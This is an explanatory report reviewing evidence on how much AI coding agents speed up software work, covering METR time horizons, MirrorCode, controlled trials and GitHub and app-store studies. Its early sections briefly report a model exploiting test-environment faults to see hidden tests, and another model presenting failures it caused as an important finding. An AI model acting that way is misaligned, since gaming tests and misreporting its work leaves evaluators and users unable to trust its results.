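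The difficulty of a task for an AI also rises unevenly with the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Difficulty therefore rose much less between three minutes and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

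Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or find the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and scored these attempts.

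Judgment tasks avoid some of these difficulties, but people have to score them, which is slow, and the scorers may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to test agents on much longer programming jobs. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version must exactly match the original's output on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees, so it cannot pass by storing the answers. The agent works in a sandbox without internet access. The 25 programs include small utilities, interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) and tools for biologists.

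Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, which may end a run long before the agent stops making progress. MirrorCode allows far more: on one of its largest tasks, a single run cost $2,600 and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. They did not strictly solve the task, because they failed one test on a rarely used command, but Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

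The Decoder reported that in the first published results, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Companies have since released stronger models, so the 56% score does not show what current models can do. Epoch AI now keeps a leaderboard that leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to seven days. Its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark as "not fully solved".

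The public programs in MirrorCode all existed before the test, so a model may have seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code. Models rebuilt several programs where the screen found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some where it did find signs. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the successes, although Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

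### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular work, with much less impressive results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the models' work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

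Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graph too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple chart.

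*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index.

A model can score 65% and still fully complete very few tasks. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To complete half of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some failures take only a minute to fix, but Hong and colleagues say that a manager would reject or return every one of these tasks if an employee submitted it.

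### How an agent can rebuild a program and fail at office work

Rebuilding gotree is a huge job, but the agent can compare its program's output with the expected output, correct any mistakes and repeat this for days. Fable 5.1 could not have learned from such a comparison that its graph was crowded, nor could GPT-6 Astra have learned that its experiment was badly set up. An agent has to notice problems like these itself, and more time doesn't help if it considers the work finished. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

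Training probably widens the difference. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This is easiest where a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

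Data from companies point the same way. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmark scores. For the same models at 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are less certain than they look because Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons instead of using horizons measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the companies' figures too low. Even if the true ratio were only ten, a model with a projected horizon of a full working day would be reliable only on real tasks of less than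 an hour.

### Where pass rates mislead

METR's original tasks are more clearly defined than most work. Each comes with complete instructions and a definite test of success, whereas a developer at the library might first have to ask three colleagues what the booking form should do. METR's human testers were also new to each task, so a two-hour task takes a newcomer two hours, and someone who already knows the project might finish it much sooner.

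Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. An agent might correct the leap-year rule by copying a function into six files. The tests would pass, but a maintainer would send the code back because the next change would have to be made six times. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight, grading one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

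Other features of these tests make agents look worse than they are. A low spending limit can turn a slow success into a failure. The harness can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, so METR adjusts its own on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its task times, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from its own test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the test makes models look slightly worse than they would across all of Epoch's work.

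Results also go out of date quickly. A METR evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and some models never get one. Pass rates don't measure how much time an agent saves its users or whether its code is secure, so researchers have to test both in other ways.

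## Controlled trials with programmers

Controlled trials directly measure how much time AI saves the people who use it. Researchers randomly choose which part of the work programmers may do with AI and forbid it for the rest. Any difference between the two parts in the difficulty of the work or the skill of the programmers should then be due to chance, so a large difference in the results probably comes from the tool. Some trials randomise people, so each programmer has the tool throughout or not at all. Others randomise tasks, so the same programmer does some with AI and some without.

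### Trials of autocomplete

The earliest trials used short exercises, and *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these trials. In the best known, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. At ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved programming exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot. Google tested three AI features together on 96 of its developers and measured a 21% speedup, but this was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

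Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied everyday work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of their developers. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 46%, which is fairly good evidence that the tool helped but weak evidence of how much. Results varied between the companies. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it.

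### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR saw problems with both kinds of trial. A basic web server probably resembles much of the code in a model's training data, which may give the AI an unfair advantage. A count of commits or pull requests can rise without any extra work, because a developer can split one change into two. They therefore timed experienced developers on real tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

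Sixteen developers took part, working on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The average task took two hours, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

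Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers in METR's trial reported their own times for each task, and those times showed a slowdown, even though the same developers believed AI had sped them up. They may have misjudged the effect because they did each task only once. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken by hand, and programmers make the same guess when they report time savings in surveys.

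The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. Someone who knows a huge project well presumably has less to gain from an assistant that has never seen it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated what other researchers might find if they repeated the trial. If the effects of AI vary between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, a repeat could plausibly find that AI reduces the time taken by as much as 55% or increases it by as much as 193%. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. The trial showed that confident forecasts can be badly wrong, but sixteen developers were too few to establish what AI did for programmers in general.

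Other studies suggest that the effect of AI depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomised. Each effect is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual results. The pooled effect was 0.33 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If results follow a bell curve, an average programmer with AI would outperform about 63% of those without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two did not differ significantly from zero, but only three of the studies took place in companies and four in open-source projects. The pooled estimate changed little as newer studies were added, although models improved rapidly over those years.

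### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its 57 participants, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup, but six of the original sixteen did not come back, and the intervals from the two trials overlap slightly.

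METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

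Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, six of them take 57 minutes each and the other four take 12 minutes each, so the total falls from ten hours to 6.5, a saving of 35%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the researchers measure a fall from six hours to 5.7 and report a saving of 5%. If the developer withholds only two of those four, the researchers measure a fall from eight hours to 6.1 and report 24%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

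The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, but METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this. If their expectations were unrelated to the time AI actually saved, the tasks they withheld would be typical and the estimate would not be biased. METR still thinks its figures probably understate the time saved. After talking to participants, it also believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

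The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the rules. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up mostly on slow tasks, the ones they finished without AI would be quicker than usual, and the trial would further understate the time AI saved. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to report how long each task had taken. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so the work done with AI and the work done without it were not always equivalent.

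### Comparing one model with another

METR has considered several other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the same-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

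Nobody had to give up AI, so the pilot avoided the main reason developers had refused to take part in the earlier trial. But because it compared two models, it cannot show how fast either group was relative to people without AI. The participants were also working on a script's running time, which a program can measure, and newer models have improved most on this kind of work. The advantage might be smaller on tasks that are harder to measure, such as designing a booking system. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note, with less review than its research papers receive.

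### Three measures of the same gain

Trials are also hard to compare because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, while a typical study used five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every context.

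People change what they do when some of their work gets easier, so even with a perfect measure of time, researchers must choose which gain to measure. In a note from May, METR (2026) distinguishes three gains. The gain on old tasks compares the time people need with and without AI for the work they did before AI was available. The gain on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work they choose once they have AI. The gain in value is how much more their work is worth, allowing for the change in what they do.

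METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Without AI, the engineer writes four of each per day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain in speed. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they write four documents and eight pull requests. This work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain on the new set of tasks is 50%.

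The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of documents. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The value then rises by 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. The weak-link formula gives the same increase for doubling one input when s is 1. In a second version of the example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the three measures differ much more.

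| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The gain on old tasks is the smallest because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of what AI has made easier, while the gain on new tasks is the largest because it counts as time saved all the hours the work would have taken by hand, even though nobody would have done it by hand. This order holds only if people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. METR warns that it could reverse if they misjudge this, as the developers in its first trial did.

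Counting only pull requests in the first version would give a gain of 100%, although the value of the engineer's work rose by 41%. Trials that measure output by counting completed tasks may therefore overstate the gain in value. Results reported as time saved need converting before they are compared with the table, because a developer who needs 18% less time can do about 22% more in an hour.

Agents widen the gap between the measures because they can make some large jobs take far less time. Suppose the library's developer spends four hours with an agent on an animated map of room bookings that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The developer did this task 30 times as fast, but the map may be worth little to the library. METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and the gain in value is much smaller than the time saved.

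### Understanding and maintaining the code

A programmer who finishes sooner with AI may understand less of the result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 people with programming experience to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the chatbot scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some of its members asked as many as 15 questions or spent over 30% of the available time writing them, which used up the time they might have saved.

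Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. Those who had it do all the work took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who let it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. However, the researchers sorted the chatbot group into six patterns of use afterwards, with only about four people in each. People who ask good questions may also learn more with or without AI. Research on students is also inconclusive. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of programming courses and found no significant effect of AI on exam results, which depended strongly on whether students could use AI in the exam.

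In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked, which is a large difference by the usual conventions.

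All the students then had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete games, and they did worse after adjusting for that. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood less of it, so a working program was a poor sign of what its author knew. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, though these groups had only seven and six members. The students who had used the agent knew they understood less but still preferred using it. Both tasks were small, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

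Borg and colleagues tested whether using AI to write code affects how easily other people can maintain it. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, people added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants were each randomly given one of these versions to extend without AI. Whether the original author had used AI made no significant difference to how long the extension took or to the quality of the resulting code. The median completion time in the first phase was 30.7% shorter with AI, but Borg and colleagues treat that figure as observational.

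These results are more consistent than they first appear. The second phase used new participants who had never seen the code, whether programmers had written it with or without AI, so the trial could not detect any loss of understanding in the programmers who wrote it. That loss matters most where programmers maintain their own code, as the library's only developer does. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before agents were common, and its programmers had worked alongside an assistant. It therefore does not show how hard it is to take over a program that nobody has read.

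### People who cannot program

Almost everyone in these trials could already program, and trials with people who cannot are scarce. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, studied videos of people vibe coding, but none showed a non-programmer, and they called for research on this group. Trials with programmers are a poor substitute because they mostly measure how much faster people do something they could already do, rather than whether someone who has never written code can finish at all and tell if the result is sound.

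AI can help programmers do work they otherwise couldn't. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that 20 of 22 participants produced working code for a difficult login task with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The closest evidence on beginners comes from Wiles and colleagues (cited by Shen and Tamkin), who found that consultants without technical training did better at data science with AI, but that the improvement disappeared when they lost access to it. That might not matter to a non-programmer who always has an agent available, except when the agent makes a mistake that only a programmer would notice. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders that included non-coders, concludes that vibe coding lets more people build software without giving them the expertise to evaluate it.

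Some skills seem to help people with vibe coding, which means building software by describing it. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested 100 students on vibe coding, writing, computer science and general reasoning. Students who wrote better or knew more computer science did better at vibe coding, and computer science knowledge still predicted performance after the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability. Because these skills cannot be randomly assigned, the study cannot show whether a course in either subject would make someone better at vibe coding.

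## Records from code repositories, app stores and companies

Controlled trials have become harder to run because many programmers refuse to work without AI. Researchers can instead use repositories to follow programmers' ordinary work through to release, but without random assignment they need another way to make a fair comparison.

### Comparing developers with counterparts a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, on who used its Copilot tools. They dated each developer's first use of an AI tool from Microsoft's data for some tools and from traces in public projects for others, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They then paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request at the same time the year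 before.

The pairing matches developers on activity because people often pick up a new tool during a burst of work, and comparing them with idle developers would attribute the burst to the tool. The gap of a year is needed because many developers who left no public trace of AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and comparing against them would have made the tools look less effective than they were.

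The estimated effect is the adopter's percentage change minus the counterpart's. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 while the counterpart goes from 10 to 11, the gains are 120% and 10%, and the estimated effect is 110 percentage points. The main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because developers experiment heavily with a new tool in the first few weeks.

Autocomplete raised commits by 36%. Interactive agents raised the commits that developers made themselves by 109%, and autonomous agents added commits of their own equal to 34% of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues add these up to get rounded cumulative gains of 40%, 140% and 180% across the three generations of tools. The 180% is only a rough guide, because it combines an autocomplete estimate from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 with estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025.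 It would be too low if the gains multiply, and too high if agents replace some of the help that autocomplete already gave.

### How far to trust the comparison

The autocomplete estimate is fairly close to the 26% gain in completed tasks that Cui, Demirer and colleagues measured in randomised trials. Adopters and their counterparts also followed parallel trends before adoption.

Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, later made 14% more commits, which the researchers treat as no effect. People who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, made 23% more. Docker may itself help people work faster, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the method's upward bias. A bias that large would leave most of the 109% increase for interactive agents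 but remove more than half of the 36% increase for autocomplete.

The timing of the gains also suggests that the tools caused them, since bursts of unrelated work would be unlikely to follow Anthropic's release dates. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect levelled off for several months, then rose sharply once Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among the earliest users of Copilot, whose underlying model did not change during the study.

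Some biases could remain. A developer may install an agent because a big project is about to start, while the counterpart may have had no such project. Anything else that made GitHub's developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 would count as an effect of the tools. The records cover only public code. GitHub's internal data for November 2025 show that public traces identified 24% of the people using its autonomous agent, although they captured 73% of what those people did with it.

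The averages also weight occasional and prolific programmers equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%. For interactive agents, the gain was 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. For autonomous agents, the gains were 105% and 7%. The most active quarter write most of the code, and adding their gains from all three generations gives about 90%, half the headline figure.

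Demirer and colleagues included only people who were already programming before they adopted a tool, so that they would not count accounts opened just to try an agent. They also left out Replit and Lovable, which are aimed mainly at people who are not developers. Their results therefore show how much more existing developers produce, and do not cover people who built their first software with an agent.

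### From lines of code to releases

The gains shrink as the code gets closer to users. The table gives the percentage increase at each stage, with totals added before rounding.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
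| Projects | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not measured | 30 |

With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before but published only 20% more releases. Part of that gap may exist because agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same job. Longer code can't explain the smaller gap between the growth in commits and the growth in releases. Smaller commits don't appear to explain it either, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

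Autonomous agents have their largest effect on lines of code and their second largest on pull requests, which they open themselves. They cannot publish releases, so the 30% total for releases includes no separate figure for them. Any help they gave towards a release is either left out or counted in the figure for interactive agents.

The release figures are also the least certain. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters had. This excludes developers whose first release came after they got an agent, who could be some of the most interesting cases. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent and 0.2% among Codex users, and neither of the last two differs significantly from zero.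 The tools may differ in quality, or Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

The shrinking gains fit the weak-link formula, though this is a fit of two adjustable numbers to five data points. Demirer and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity of substitution, 0.25, from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only at the first stage. Given a 228% gain in lines of code, the formula predicts a 9% gain in releases, close to the measured 10%.

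The same formula predicts that interactive agents would also raise releases by about 9% if all they did was write code faster. The measured increase is 20%, about twice the prediction, and the gap between prediction and measurement is even wider for files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. If so, the bottleneck is already moving, and an estimate of 0.25 does not limit the rise in releases to 9%.

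### More apps, but no more use

Gains by individual developers should eventually raise total output. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub carried Claude Code's signature, which is probably an undercount of its share because developers can commit its work under their own names. The monthly numbers of accepted pull requests and new public repositories rose steadily from 2019 to 2024, then climbed well above that trend from early 2025. Pull requests accelerated more than new repositories, as was also the case for individual developers.

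Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month in 2023 and 2024, compared with about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though the growth began in 2024, before agents were common. On Google Play, new Android apps fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

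Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were roughly stable for iPhone and Android apps between 2024 and 2025, and fell for Chrome extensions, as they had before agents arrived. (SourceForge has no comparable usage data.) The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

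The data cannot distinguish between two explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because agents make it easy to publish without the testing and polishing that would win users. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited attention, since people find apps through search rankings and recommendations that have no more room than before. Better agents might fix poor quality, but they would increase the competition for attention.

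Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps have not matched people's tastes more closely, because such apps would have attracted at least a modest audience. The rising share of ignored apps is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the number of apps that find a small audience may also be rising. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. The agents had also been available for barely a year, and an app can take longer than three months to find its users. Software built for internal use, such as a booking system that a library builds for its own staff, would never appear in a store.

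### What happens to a project that adopts an agent

The results are less favourable when studies follow projects instead of people. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracked open-source projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted one. The adopters comprised 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use and 117 that already had files for AI-assisted code editors such as Cursor.

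In projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. The gain was largest in the first month, when commits more than doubled. In projects where developers already had an AI editor, commits rose by only 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% fewer to 23% more. Activity in those projects rose slightly and briefly around adoption, but was below its expected level six months later.

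Several factors help explain the gap between the 3% and the 180%. These editors can run agents themselves, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of agent. These projects were also larger and busier, and Demirer and colleagues found that autonomous agents added only 7% to the commits of the busiest developers. A project's total also includes work by people who never use an agent, and a developer who works faster may spend the extra time on a different project.

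Adopting an agent also seemed to make the code harder to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues used SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it, to count warnings about possible faults and score how hard the code is to follow. Warnings rose by about 18% in both groups, but the rise was statistically significant only in projects new to AI. The complexity score rose by 35% in those projects and 43% in the others. The 43% rise is more worrying because those projects had no lasting increase in output.

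In the projects with earlier AI tools, complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent must explain part of the rise. A warning also may not indicate a real fault.

Hao He and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on projects that adopted Cursor. According to Agarwal and colleagues, that study found a short-term gain in speed but also more technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes slower). If this debt does slow later work, a gain measured in the first months will overstate the gain over several years, but the records of agent use are still too short to test this.

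### How widely projects use agents

Most popular GitHub projects that tried coding agents in mid-2025 used them very little. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular projects from May to July of that year. The average was almost 11 per project, but the median was only one or two, so a few projects accounted for much of the activity. The data excluded projects with no agent pull requests, so typical use across all popular projects was lower still.

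In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had reviewed, changed or commented on an agent's pull request. Raida found much higher participation in projects with five contributors or fewer. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since one person is 20% of a team of five but only 1% of a team of 100. Usually one person oversaw the agent's work, often both reviewing and editing the code. These months were the first in which GitHub's autonomous agent was available, so use has probably grown a great deal since.

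Heavy use of AI can bring only a small increase in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, applies a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

That is far below the gains that Demirer and colleagues report, but the two studies measure different things. The *Science* study estimates how much AI added to output at a given level of use across a large population, while Demirer and colleagues estimate how much more people produce after they choose a particular tool. Classifier errors in identifying who uses AI also tend to make its effect look smaller. The results seem to differ on who benefits, too. The *Science* study found gains among experienced developers,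 while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active. Both findings can be true, because an experienced developer may make few public commits.

### Code written by AI inside companies

Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

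The share of code written by AI does not measure productivity. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a week and AI now writes 90% of its code, the team might still produce 1,000 lines, of which people write 100, or it might produce 10,000, of which people write 1,000. The share also leaves out the time people spend on instructions and review. It counts lines of code, the stage at which Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains and the weakest connection to what users receive.

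Epoch AI tried to measure the work in hours instead. It studied the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers can use Codex on its own code. Three AI models read each of 7,524 accepted pull requests and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread the hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change.

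Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. The share a year earlier was 2%, but that was only about two of 101 working days. The later quarters of 2025 give a more reliable baseline of around 1%. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work, measured the same way, rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026.

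The estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If they were all double the true figure, the days rated at 24 hours would contain 12 hours of work, which a person could manage by working late. Such an error alone would not explain the growth, because the same models judged both the old and new changes.

Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs. In METR's terms, this is the gain on new tasks.

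The approach comes from Amy Deng of METR, who had AI models estimate time savings from transcripts of METR staff working with coding agents. A full transcript includes the person's requests and the agent's failed attempts, so it contains more information than the finished change. METR found that the models' estimates were consistently within a factor of two to three of human estimates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a ten-minute job from a day's work, but not a 50% gain from a doubling. Epoch AI warns that this check does not apply to its own figures, because its models were given only the finished code and a description of it.

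### Is AI speeding up AI research?

How fast an AI company's models improve is a better measure than code or hours. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 estimating this rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

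METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

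When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend.

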